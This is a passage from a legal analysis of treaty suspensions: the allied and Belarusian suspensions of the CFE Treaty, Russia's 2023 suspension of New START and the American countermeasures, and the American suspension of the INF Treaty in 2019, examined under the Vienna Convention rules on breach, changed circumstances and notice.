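Russia reacted calmly. In its *Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment on the Decision* (2011), the Foreign Ministry called the allies' motives understandable and said there was "nothing dramatic" in their decision. It argued that the two sides were now in the same position, since Russia neither supplied military information nor asked for any. That was inaccurate, because Russia had declared itself free of the numerical limits and the allies had not. But the comment suggests why the countermeasure failed. The allies were withholding data that Russia said it was not asking for, and Russia still received military information under other European agreements, such as the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights.

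### The dispute with Belarus

After 2011 the allies continued to exchange data and inspections with each other and with the treaty's other parties, including Russia's ally Belarus. Belarus had long been suspected of passing the data to Moscow, according to Just Security's *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE*. The suspicions became more serious in 2022, when Belarus assisted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That June Belarus announced that it was ready to resume verification, so the allies had to either admit its inspectors in wartime or turn them away without a clear legal ground.

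The Czech Republic and Poland stopped carrying out CFE Treaty obligations toward Belarus. In August 2022 the Czech Republic gave notice of its suspension through the communications network of the OSCE, Europe's regional security organisation. On 21 March 2023 the Polish government decided not to apply specified articles of the treaty to Belarus because of that country's part in the war in Ukraine. The depositary's published notices include neither step.

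Belarus replied with a law suspending the treaty toward Poland and the Czech Republic. *Belarus suspends CFE Treaty with Poland, Czechia* (2023), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, gives Belarus's argument that the two states had decided not to fulfil their obligations to it. Belarus claimed that it could therefore suspend the treaty toward them under Article 60(2)(b), the rule for a specially affected party. In practice, it would stop sending them data and accepting their inspectors. In its notice of 30 October 2023, Belarus promised to keep performing the treaty toward all other parties.

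Belarus had a better legal argument than Russia had in 2007. It named a ground that the Convention recognises and suspended the treaty only towards the two states it accused. Its accusation is also hard to dismiss, because helping to invade Ukraine, though a grave wrong, did not breach Belarus's duty to exchange data with Poland. The Czechs and Poles might have called their steps countermeasures, but the International Law Commission's 2001 articles leave open whether states other than the direct victim may take them. Belarus was weaker on procedure, because it announced the suspension only after making it, without the three months' notice that Article 65 normally requires.

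Poland objected under Article 65 on 28 November 2023, without giving reasons. The two governments were then supposed to seek a peaceful settlement. The depositary's record contains no sign of one, and by the following June both had suspended the treaty toward all parties.

### The notices of 2023 and 2024

On 7 November 2023, the day Russia's withdrawal took effect, NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". It called it "unsustainable" for the allies to keep to the treaty while Russia did not. Sullivan (2023) added in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that some parties outside NATO supported the move.

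Just Security notes that the allies had lived with that imbalance for more than 15 years, and argues that Belarus was the deciding factor. Suspension let them refuse Belarusian inspectors without breaching the treaty. The allies also had a military reason, as the State Department said that suspension would remove restrictions affecting "planning, deployments, and exercises" (Giveh and Kimball, 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*).

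Withdrawal would have achieved both aims, but the allies may not have been able to agree on it. Türkiye insisted that the treaty's principles were still needed, including the flank limits that protected Türkiye, while Poland said it might still withdraw. France wrote that it had suspended the treaty "to preserve the possibility that performance of the CFE Treaty might resume". The American and Italian notices, nearly identical in wording, give the same reason.

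The table compares ten of the notices.

| State | Date of notice | Ground given | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 6 November 2023 | Russia's war and withdrawal, creating "special urgency" | 7 November 2023 |
| France | 7 November 2023 | Consequences of Russia's withdrawal, and the war | 7 December 2023 |
| United States | 7 November 2023 | Fundamental change of circumstances | 7 December 2023 |
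| Belgium | 7 November 2023 | Fundamental change of circumstances | 7 February 2024 |
| Canada | 7 November 2023 | Russia's withdrawal changes the conditions behind the treaty | 7 February 2024 |
| Portugal | 24 November 2023 | Fundamental change of circumstances | 29 February 2024 |
| Denmark | 7 November 2023 | Fundamental change of circumstances | 150 days after receipt |
| Germany | 10 November 2023 | Fundamental change, and harm to its supreme interests | 8 April 2024 |
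| Poland | 4 June 2024 | Fundamental change of circumstances | 23 May 2024 |
| Spain | 1 July 2024 | Fundamental change of circumstances | Three months after receipt |

Fifteen of the 22 NATO states in the treaty cited a fundamental change of circumstances, in wording close to Article 62. Greece and the Czech Republic referred to NATO's statement and their rights under international law. Türkiye reported only that it had completed its internal procedures. Outside NATO, Moldova also cited a fundamental change. Georgia and Kazakhstan, which gave notice only in December 2025, offered no reason. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine have sent no notice, although Graef writes that Ukraine in effect stopped carrying out the treaty when Russia invaded in February 2022.

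### Whether the allies had firmer grounds than Russia

The allies that pleaded a fundamental change could rely on Article 62, which expressly allows suspension, whereas Russia had to argue that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. The plea is still difficult. In April 2007 a commenter on Opinio Juris guessed that Russia might try it but doubted it would succeed, because the Danube judgment had set an "incredibly high bar".

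The American notice contains the fullest argument for meeting that bar. The United States wrote that in 1990 the signatories did not foresee one party launching a full-scale invasion of another, and that they would never have limited their own forces without limiting Russia's. It added that the war and Russia's withdrawal together had made the remaining obligations "essentially different". Because the CFE Treaty was meant to prevent a large-scale attack in Europe, this argument ties the change to the treaty's purpose much more closely than Hungary's did in the Danube case.

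Two of the conditions are harder to satisfy. The first is that the parties must not have foreseen the change. They plainly foresaw that a state might leave, because the treaty has a withdrawal clause and requires a conference after any party gives notice. The parties held that conference on 29 June 2023. The United States, however, relied on the combination of withdrawal and war.

The other condition is that the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. Belgium called those duties "excessively burdensome and unreasonable", but a heavier burden is not enough. Germany made the better argument that its remaining duties had become largely unilateral because of the treaty's design and Russia's weight in it. But Russia had sent no inspectors and accepted no limits since 2007, so in practice the allies' duties were as one-sided in October 2023 as they were a month later.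 The change in November was legal, because the allies could no longer say that Russia was still bound and in breach.

The allies might have done better to invoke Article 60, on material breach. In their view, Russia had been breaching the treaty for almost 16 years, yet none of their notices cites the article. Material breach would have been simpler to argue before 7 November 2023, while Russia was still a party.

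Some allies also had to explain a change of position. In 2008 the Czech Republic objected to Russia's suspension because the treaty did not provide for one and the parties had not consented to it. Both objections applied equally to its own suspension. Türkiye had also objected that the treaty did not provide for suspension, but later suspended it without naming a ground. Hollis observed that Russia's 2007 announcement gave no legal basis beyond a general claim to conform with international law, and the Czech notice of 2023 gives little more.

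The United States was more consistent, because its 2007 objection had left room for a suspension that customary law did justify.

Overall, the allied suspensions have a stronger legal basis than Russia's, mainly because of the war. Their case is strongest where the state cited Article 62 or the equivalent customary rule and gave proper notice. No party objected to any of them through the depositary, which carries some legal weight under Article 65.

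### Belarus suspends toward everyone

In spring 2024 Belarus extended its suspension to all parties. BelTA's *Belarusian parliament approves bill on suspension of CFE Treaty* describes the bill as a response to the NATO suspensions. The presidential administration argued that the NATO suspensions had already stopped the treaty from functioning, according to Interfax (2024). The president signed the law on 24 May, and the notice of 12 June again cited Article 60. Belarus said it was not withdrawing and its armed forces would keep following their internal procedures for carrying out the treaty, but it would no longer share data or exchange inspections.

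Article 60 fits Belarus's second notice less well than its first. The NATO suspensions were a breach only if they were unlawful, and Belarus had not objected to them. The rule for a specially affected party, which Belarus had used in 2023, does not cover a suspension toward states that had done nothing wrong, such as Kazakhstan, which had not suspended the treaty at that point. Belarus would have needed the broader rule, which covers a breach that changes every party's position, but it did not specify a paragraph in its notice.

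### No agreed procedure

The CFE Treaty sets a notice period for withdrawal but none for suspension, so each government chose its own. Canada, Belgium, Portugal and Spain gave about three months, in line with Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Germany, Denmark, Iceland and Moldova gave 150 days, the period in the treaty's withdrawal clause, as Russia had in 2007. Germany also used the clause's wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests. The United States, France, Britain and the Netherlands gave 30 days, and Italy gave nine.

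Bulgaria was the only state to invoke the Convention's exception for "special urgency" in those words, though the American and Dutch notices also called suspension urgent. The claim of urgency is hard to accept, because Russia had announced its withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and everyone knew when it would take effect. A notice sent in early August would have satisfied the three-month rule. The allies were late because they took months to agree on a response, which is understandable but does not seem to be the kind of urgency the exception is meant for.

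Because the suspensions began on different dates, the United States, Britain and France no longer had to take part in the annual data exchange due on 15 December 2023, but Canada, Denmark and Germany still owed data to one another. Greece, Luxembourg, Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave no date of effect, so other parties could not tell from the notices when their duties toward those states had ended. Hungary said in its notice of 30 April 2024 that suspension would begin three months later, but gave the start date as "30 April, 2024". Poland's suspension took effect 12 days before Poland sent its notice, although its foreign ministry had announced a suspension the previous November.

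The depositary did not resolve any of this. Its task was to pass on what the parties sent, which it generally did within days. It circulated Poland's objection three days after it was dated and Belarus's second notice after five, without commenting on the merits of either. The Netherlands was both the depositary and a party, so it had to address its own notice to itself, asking the depositary to inform the other parties of its "claim to suspend".

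Portugal followed the Convention's procedure most closely. It announced that it intended to suspend the treaty, asked the depositary to report any objections within three months, and confirmed the suspension only after none had arrived. The depositary's table of parties has columns for renunciation and termination but none for suspension, and Russia is the only state with an entry in either column.

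## Russia, the United States and New START, 2022 to 2026

New START had only two parties, so a withdrawal by either would have ended it. If one suspended the treaty, the other had no fellow parties to consult about a response. Russia announced its suspension in February 2023, fifteen years after its suspension of the CFE Treaty took effect. In 2007 it had claimed release from every CFE limit. It promised to keep New START's limits, but stopped the inspections and data exchanges that let the United States check that it was doing so. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return. Neither government changed its position before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

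### Limits, inspections and the way out

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. It followed START I, a 1991 treaty that let each side keep 6,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*, a 2025 law journal article on what the United States should do after the treaty's expiry, lists the three central limits. Both sides had met them by the February 2018 deadline. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal digest published for the American Society of International Law, gives Russia's last declared totals, for 1 September 2022, and the American totals for 1 March 2023.

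| What the treaty counted | Limit | Russia, September 2022 | United States, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 |
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Russia was far below New START's limit on missiles and bombers, but only one warhead below the warhead limit. So the warhead limit was the one that constrained Russia, and it was also the hardest for the United States to check from a distance.

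Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, up to ten at missile, submarine and bomber bases and up to eight at sites that held only non-deployed or converted equipment. The two governments exchanged full databases of their forces every March and September and notified each other when a missile or launcher changed its status or location. They also shared telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight, for a number of launches agreed each year. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. A Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year, dealt with disputes and practical problems. By February 2023 the parties had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

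Inspectors relied on the database and the notifications to know what they should find at a base, and their inspections showed whether the data were accurate. If a government refused inspections but kept sending data, the other side would have figures it could not check.

Article XIV of New START let a party withdraw under the usual supreme-interests clause, but the treaty had no clause on suspension. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments agreed to the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. A suspension of New START could therefore last until February 2026 at most, whereas Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty, which had no end date, could go on indefinitely.

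### From a pandemic pause to a refused inspection

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. From mid-2021 they discussed resuming inspections but did not reach an agreement, and in June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause. On 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Within a day Russia declared all of its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection.

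The treaty's protocol allowed temporary exemptions. The State Department said the clause covered specific conditions at a specific facility that made an inspection difficult, and that Russia had named neither a condition nor a facility. Russia instead said that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so that only the Americans could inspect. It also said that it remained "fully committed" to the treaty.

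Russia's complaint was about reciprocity. If the United States had really barred Russian inspectors, Russia might have refused American ones as a countermeasure, but a clause exempting individual sites did not suit that argument. It is also doubtful that the United States had barred them. The Biden administration said that Russian inspectors had valid visas and could take commercial flights, and that Russian aircraft had usable routes. Russia could have tested this by asking for an inspection, but according to the State Department, it last gave notice of an inspection team on 25 February 2020, before the pandemic pause.

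The Bilateral Consultative Commission was the obvious place to settle the matter, and the two sides scheduled a session in Cairo for late November 2022, their first in a year. Russia called it off shortly before it was due to open. Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*, reports that Russia attributed the decision to "the political level". A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman blamed very poor relations with Washington. The protocol required the parties to hold a session within 45 days of the date first proposed, but Russia refused to set a new date. Russia had kept its seat in the CFE Treaty's standing body for more than seven years after suspending that treaty, but it abandoned New START's commission before suspending New START.

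In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by denying inspections and by failing to hold the commission session. A department spokesman said on 1 February that Russia could return to compliance by admitting inspectors and attending a session. On 8 February the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the findings and ruled out concessions on compliance until Washington abandoned what the ministry called a hostile policy. It also affirmed its "unwavering commitment" to New START. Putin suspended the treaty on 21 February.

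### The speech of 21 February and the law of 28 February

Putin announced the suspension of New START in his annual address to parliament on 21 February 2023, three days before the first anniversary of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said that Russia was not withdrawing from the treaty. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) cites a Guardian report that the White House had thought he might withdraw.

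Both houses of parliament approved the suspension the next day. Putin signed the law on 28 February, and it took effect at once. Under this law, only the president can decide to return to the treaty (Bugos 2023, *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*).

In 2007 Russia had at least followed the notice period in the CFE Treaty's withdrawal clause. In 2023 it suspended New START a week after the speech, far short of the three months' notice that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires. It is hard to see what special urgency Russia could plead, since American military aid to Ukraine had been flowing for a year and no inspector had entered a Russian base since the pandemic began.

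Putin also required the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia would resume the treaty. The Foreign Ministry asked more loosely for honest American efforts toward "general de-escalation". Russia's CFE conditions had concerned conventional forces in Europe and the terms of that treaty. Of the 2023 conditions, only the one about French and British weapons concerned nuclear arms, and neither country was a party to New START. The Bilateral Consultative Commission could not have met any of the 2023 conditions.

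### What Russia dropped and what it promised to keep

Inspections had already stopped when, on 28 February 2023, Russia also stopped sending the notifications that New START required. In March it did not supply its twice-yearly data. It turned down an American proposal for a commission session that month, so the two sides could not agree on how many missile tests to share telemetry for. Parsie writes that the State Department, in its report covering 2023, counted at least five violated provisions, three more than the year before.

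Russia promised to observe New START's numerical limits until the treaty expired and to keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches. The launch notices came under a separate 1988 agreement between the two countries, so the numerical limits were the only part of New START itself that Russia promised to keep. Neither promise covered the duty not to interfere with American satellites. That duty mattered more once satellites became the main way to check Russia's compliance.

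If Russia's suspension was valid, the treaty's limits no longer bound it, and it could drop its promise to observe them by changing its policy, subject only to a vague duty not to obstruct the treaty's resumption. If the suspension was invalid, as the United States maintained, the limits still bound Russia and the promise added no legal obligation.

Russia had a legal reason to present its compliance with the limits as voluntary. Article 44 of the Vienna Convention generally bars a state from using changed circumstances to be released from only part of a treaty. Russia instead suspended all of New START and volunteered to respect the numerical limits, which had the same practical effect as a partial release.

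### Fundamental change and the war in Ukraine

On the day of the speech, the Foreign Ministry argued that the United States was openly seeking to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and working to undermine its national security. The ministry said this contradicted the principles in New START's preamble, without which nobody would have signed the treaty. It argued that the result was a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a ground for suspending a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

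Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, and Marshall Brown, another American who had worked on the negotiation, answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 2 March. They argued that New START has no provision for suspension, and that American help for Ukraine does not affect the basis of the treaty's obligations or transform their extent.

Gottemoeller and Brown's point about the missing provision does not settle the matter, because the Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty on the Convention's own grounds even if the treaty has no provision for it. The rest of their argument is much stronger. The 1,550-warhead ceiling required the same of Russia in 2023 as it had in 2010, and Russia can hardly claim that the ceilings have become a different burden when it volunteered to stay under them.

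Russia had a better argument about the inspections. It called American requests to visit its nuclear bases "insane" and "openly cynical", because Ukraine had tried to strike the same bases with what Russia said was American help. Russia arguably did not agree in 2010 to admit inspectors from a country that was helping an enemy attack the site. This would justify refusing inspections at the bases Ukraine had attacked, and perhaps all inspections during the war, but it wouldn't excuse Russia from sending notifications or attending a meeting in Cairo.

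The preamble helps Russia less than it may seem. Parsie quotes the treaty's language of "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation", and little of that was left by 2023. But Washington and Moscow had limited their nuclear arsenals since 1972, through long periods of hostility, and the treaty's 18 inspections a year show that neither side meant to rely on trust.

Article 62 also bars a state from pleading a change that results from its own breach, including the breach of a duty outside the treaty that it owes to another party. The American policy that Russia complained of was a response to the invasion, which violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Russia denies that the invasion was unlawful, but if it was, the plea fails on this ground alone.

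### The alleged American breach

Russia also accused the United States of a material breach. To get under the limits, the United States had converted 56 launch tubes for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted as nuclear launchers and bombers. Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. If those 97 launchers and bombers still counted, the American total in March 2023 would have been 897 against a limit of 800.

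The claim that the United States had exceeded a central limit was potentially Russia's best ground for suspension, because exceeding one would plainly violate an essential provision. A material breach would also have let Russia suspend the inspections while keeping the limits, which a fundamental change of circumstances would not.

It was difficult to prove whether Russia's complaint was valid. The State Department said that it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. That required Russian inspectors to travel, and Russia had sent none since early 2020. Russia could also have pursued the complaint in the treaty's commission, but it refused to attend.

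Russia had also complained about the conversions for years before agreeing to the 2021 extension, which its Foreign Ministry praised for preserving "a balance of interests". That agreement could count as acquiescence under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, although Russia could answer that the Soviet Union had rejected that rule. Even so, it is difficult for Russia to argue that the alleged violation was grave enough to suspend the treaty two years after extending it with the issue unresolved.

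The Foreign Ministry also repeated its August 2022 argument that sanctions had weakened verification. On 15 March 2023 the State Department published a rebuttal of each Russian claim. It called the suspension "legally invalid" and said that Russia "remains bound by its obligations under the treaty". On that view, each notification Russia failed to send was a new breach.

### The American countermeasures

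As the injured party, the United States could have responded to a material breach by suspending the treaty. Johnson notes that Republican senators introduced the No START Treaty Act, which declared that the United States should withdraw. The Biden administration instead took countermeasures, which a senior official said let Washington act "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves".

The administration had already tried not responding in kind. It kept sending Russia notifications for about three months, from March through May 2023, after Russia had stopped sending its own, before stopping as well. The NATO allies had done much the same under the CFE Treaty for almost four years.

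The United States confirmed that Russia would not supply its data update due on 30 March 2023, and then withheld its own. The full update details facilities and forces, including numbers of deployed warheads and delivery vehicles. In mid-May the administration published the overall US totals. The US Department of State's 1 June fact sheet, *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), describes these totals as a small portion of the data withheld.

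**Notifications.** From 1 June the United States stopped notifying Russia of changes in the status or location of its missiles and launchers. Most of these notices help the other side verify compliance, especially in combination with inspections, so they were less useful to Russia, which had stopped inspecting.

**Inspections.** On the same date the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, denied pending applications and cancelled the standing clearances for Russian inspection aircraft. Russia had complained in 2022 that its inspectors could not come, and until these measures American officials had been able to reply that nothing prevented them. The complaint was true from June 2023 onward, although by then Russia had been refusing American inspectors for ten months.

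The United States said that it would not provide telemetry on its missile tests. The State Department listed this as a fourth countermeasure, but its own explanation suggests that it was not one. The treaty required the parties to exchange telemetry only for the number of launches they agreed on in the commission each year. Without a session there was no agreed number, so the United States apparently owed no telemetry and needed no legal excuse for withholding it.

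The following table compares the two sides' conduct from June 2023.

| Duty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Central limits | Promised to observe them | Continued to observe them |
| Inspections | Refused since August 2022 | Barred Russian inspectors from June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from March 2023, but published totals in May |
| Treaty notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
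| Consultative commission | Refused to meet | Called for a session |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |

The United States also kept notifying Russia of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. It said it would fulfil every New START duty not covered by the countermeasures, including the duty not to interfere with satellites.

The administration designed the measures so it could undo them quickly. It could send the next database on schedule, resume notifications on any day and issue new visas. It told Russia about the measures in advance and said it would reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. None of them changed the size or readiness of American forces, a change that would have been harder to reverse.

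The American measures were also plainly proportionate, because the United States withheld only what Russia was withholding. Johnson calls them arguably legal under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. Their purpose is harder to defend. The fact sheet gives the lawful one, inducing Russia to return to compliance. But National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, announcing the June measures, said they would also uphold reciprocity and ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to follow. That is a sensible policy, and a government may have several motives, but denying benefits to a violator is not by itself a lawful purpose for a countermeasure.

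The measures failed to put pressure on Russia. It had presumably expected to lose American data when it suspended the treaty in February, and it had not used its inspection rights for three years. The NATO allies had run into the same problem with the CFE Treaty in 2011.

### What Washington could tell about Russian warheads

Without inspections and data, the United States had to rely on its own satellites and other remote sensing. These work well for silos, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide, but much less well for warheads, because one missile can carry several under its nose cone. Parsie cites a State Department official who said in 2022 that the United States does not know how to do "effective verification" of warheads separately from the missiles and bombers that carry them.

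In its last declaration, Russia reported 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers. It was one warhead below the treaty's limit, so loading two more onto a single missile would have broken it, but Russia could still have deployed 160 more missiles and bombers. The easiest way for Russia to cheat would therefore have been to add warheads to the missiles it already had, which was also the violation satellites were least likely to detect.

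In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was probably below the New START warhead limit at the end of 2022, but that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed below the limit throughout the year. The department recorded this as a concern and did not accuse Russia of exceeding the limit. It warned that if inspections did not resume, it might lose the ability to check Russia's compliance with the limit.

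The next report, covering 2023, was similarly mixed. The department assessed that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit on deployed warheads that year but, as Johnson notes, reported that it could not verify this. These statements are compatible because an intelligence estimate can show that a small excess is unlikely without giving the proof that an inspection would. The judgement for 2023 sounds slightly firmer than the one for 2022, although the United States had less Russian data in 2023. The firmer wording probably reflects the absence of any sign of a build-up more than better knowledge. The Pentagon had said repeatedly that it saw no change in the posture of Russia's strategic forces.

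Critics thought the estimate too confident. Matthew Costlow argued that it was hard to believe, because Russia had been close to the limit in 2022 and had since fielded missiles that can carry several warheads. On this view, the United States could have missed a breach. Nothing in the public record rules out a small excess, but a large one would have been harder to hide, since it would have involved work on many missiles at many bases.

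The uncertainty mattered under American law because the Senate, when it approved New START, had required the executive to determine whether any Russian noncompliance threatened American national security interests. In January 2023 the administration found that it did not, and that no "strategic imbalance" existed. The administration did not find a threat for 2023 either, a finding that could have justified withdrawal. Robert Peters, another critic, concluded that either the treaty did not benefit American security or the State Department was playing down the Russian threat.

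Russia's promise to stay within the treaty's limits had some value. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in February 2023 that, without any arms control, both countries could roughly double their deployed strategic forces by loading their missiles and bombers to capacity. An undetected excess of a few warheads would have been small by comparison. A treaty without inspections could still restrain a mass build-up as long as both sides chose to comply, but it could not assure either side that the other was within the exact limit.

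### The offer of September 2025

The United States asked for talks several times. In June 2023 Sullivan offered to discuss nuclear arms control with Russia and China without preconditions, and both reportedly refused. In December 2023 Russia rejected an American proposal to discuss nuclear risks and a framework for the period after New START. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said he saw no basis for such talks while Washington was waging a "hybrid war" against Russia.

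On 22 September 2025, less than five months before the treaty expired, Putin offered to keep observing its limits for another year. The treaty could not be formally extended again, because the parties had used its only extension in 2021. His offer was a political pledge that would have prolonged the arrangement in place since 2023, under which the limits remained but there were no inspections or data to verify compliance.

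The offer would have kept both sides from adding warheads while negotiators looked for something better, and Russia would have given up little, since it had already promised to respect the same numbers. But the United States still could not have checked the Russian total, and a bilateral limit would not have covered China. A few days before the treaty expired, President Trump said, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*).

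Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department arms control official, defended the decision in February 2026. *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that an extension would not have been "beneficial for the United States", even if it had been legally possible. He pointed to China's build-up, and his argument concerns China far more than Russia's suspension. This was a shift, since American officials had spent three years insisting that Russia return to full compliance with the treaty.

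In August 2026, six months after New START expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) gave Moscow's different account, reporting that Russia had offered to extend the limits and that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions. Both accounts are incomplete, because Russia had itself refused talks in 2023 and the United States did pass up a restraint that Russia was willing to continue.

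### Expiry

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia never resumed the duties it had suspended, and the expiry ended any argument over whether it still had to. The United States may still hold claims over the breaches it alleged, but it is hard to see what remedy it would seek for inspections it can no longer carry out. Other agreements survived, including limits on the size of nuclear tests and arrangements for emergency communication, but for the first time since 1972, no agreement limited the size of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

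Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from the suspension onward. The phrase fairly describes the treaty's verification system but undervalues its limits. Both governments said they were observing the limits until the end, and the United States did not accuse Russia of exceeding them in its reports for 2022 and 2023.

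Specialists disagree about whether the treaty's numerical limits or its verification measures are more worth recovering. Johnson, writing before the treaty expired, argued that the United States should keep to the limits on its own, publish its totals and not interfere with Russian satellites, even if Russia exceeded the limits, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. He argued this mainly because a new arms race would cost more than restraint. Albertson instead proposes a new treaty with Russia built on data exchanges, notifications, inspections and a standing commission. He would either drop the numerical limits or set them well above the old ones, so that the United States could respond to China.

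Albertson's proposal would reverse Russia's 2023 choice to keep to New START's numerical limits but refuse verification. Russia would be hard to persuade, because its objection to American inspectors at its nuclear bases would apply at least as strongly to a treaty that also opened warhead storage sites to them. Johnson's plan needs no Russian consent, but it would give the United States no new information about Russian forces.

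### After the Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* reported that Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China. The leaders issued a joint declaration, which the White House published as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

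In the last of the declaration's four points, the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985. They also said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text mentions neither New START nor its limits. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, which cites Reuters, the leaders set no timeline for the dialogue and did not refer to a three-way arms reduction agreement. Trump acknowledged afterwards that such an agreement would be difficult.

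A dialogue on risks is still more than Russia would accept in December 2023. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that Putin called the meeting "highly productive". But the declaration contains no commitment to limit forces, exchange data or admit inspectors, and the formula it repeats is weak evidence of restraint. The same three countries joined the other two permanent members of the UN Security Council in a pledge on arms control in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

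China is the largest obstacle to the agreement that Trump wants. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had 620 warheads, Russia 5,420 and the United States 5,042, counting those in storage. When New START expired, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" (Outlook India, 2026). Fudan University professor Zhao Minghao expects informal restraint and smaller steps, such as advance notice of major exercises, before any treaty.

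The United States' insistence on including China makes a new limit on Russian forces less likely in the near term, and Russia's record under New START gives American senators a reason to doubt any new treaty. In February 2023, before Putin's speech, three senior Democratic senators who had supported arms control with Moscow warned that Russia's compliance would be critical to how the Senate judged a future agreement.

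## Three other suspensions: the INF Treaty, Iran's nuclear inspections and Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty duties

Russia set no end date for either of its suspensions, claimed to suspend each treaty as a whole, and could have withdrawn from either treaty instead. Three suspensions by other states each differ in one of these ways. In February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal at the same time, so the suspension could last six months at most. In July 2025 Iran stopped cooperating with international nuclear inspectors but stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires the inspections. Later that month Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Treaty, from which a state cannot withdraw while it is at war.

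| | INF Treaty | Iran's inspections | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit rule | Six months' notice, if supreme interests are in jeopardy | Three months' notice to leave the NPT on the same test; no separate exit from inspections | Six months' notice with reasons, but no effect during armed conflict |
| What the state stopped | All its treaty duties | Cooperation with inspectors | All its treaty duties |
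| What it promised | To stay if Russia complied | To remain in the NPT and its safeguards agreement | To return after the war |
| End of the suspension | 2 August 2019 | When Iran's security council decides | When Russia's aggression ends |

### The United States and the INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. President Trump first announced that he would leave the treaty on 20 October 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* that his administration gave Russia 60 days in December to return to compliance.

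On 1 February 2019 Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, said that the suspension of the INF Treaty would begin the next day, when the United States also gave formal notice of withdrawal. The White House (2019) said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed to bring Russia back into compliance. Pompeo said Russia could save the treaty only by returning to "full and verifiable compliance" within six months.

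The State Department based the withdrawal on the treaty's supreme-interests clause, Article XV. It justified the suspension under customary law, citing Russia's material breach. It therefore did not need Russia's CFE argument that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. If Russia had fielded the missile, it had broken the treaty's central ban, which is a material breach under any interpretation.

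The effect on the other parties is harder to justify. Pifer notes in *What the death of the INF Treaty means for Kyiv* that the United States also sent its notice to the Soviet successor states it treated as parties, including Ukraine. Ukraine had done nothing wrong. Building a banned missile would break the duty owed to every party, not just Russia, so the United States would have needed the Article 60 rule for a breach that radically changes every party's position. Secretly returning to a banned class of missile is a fair example of such a breach.

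Russia also had about two months' notice, even counting from the December warning, instead of the usual three. This is a minor flaw, because the Convention did not bind the United States and customary law sets no fixed period.

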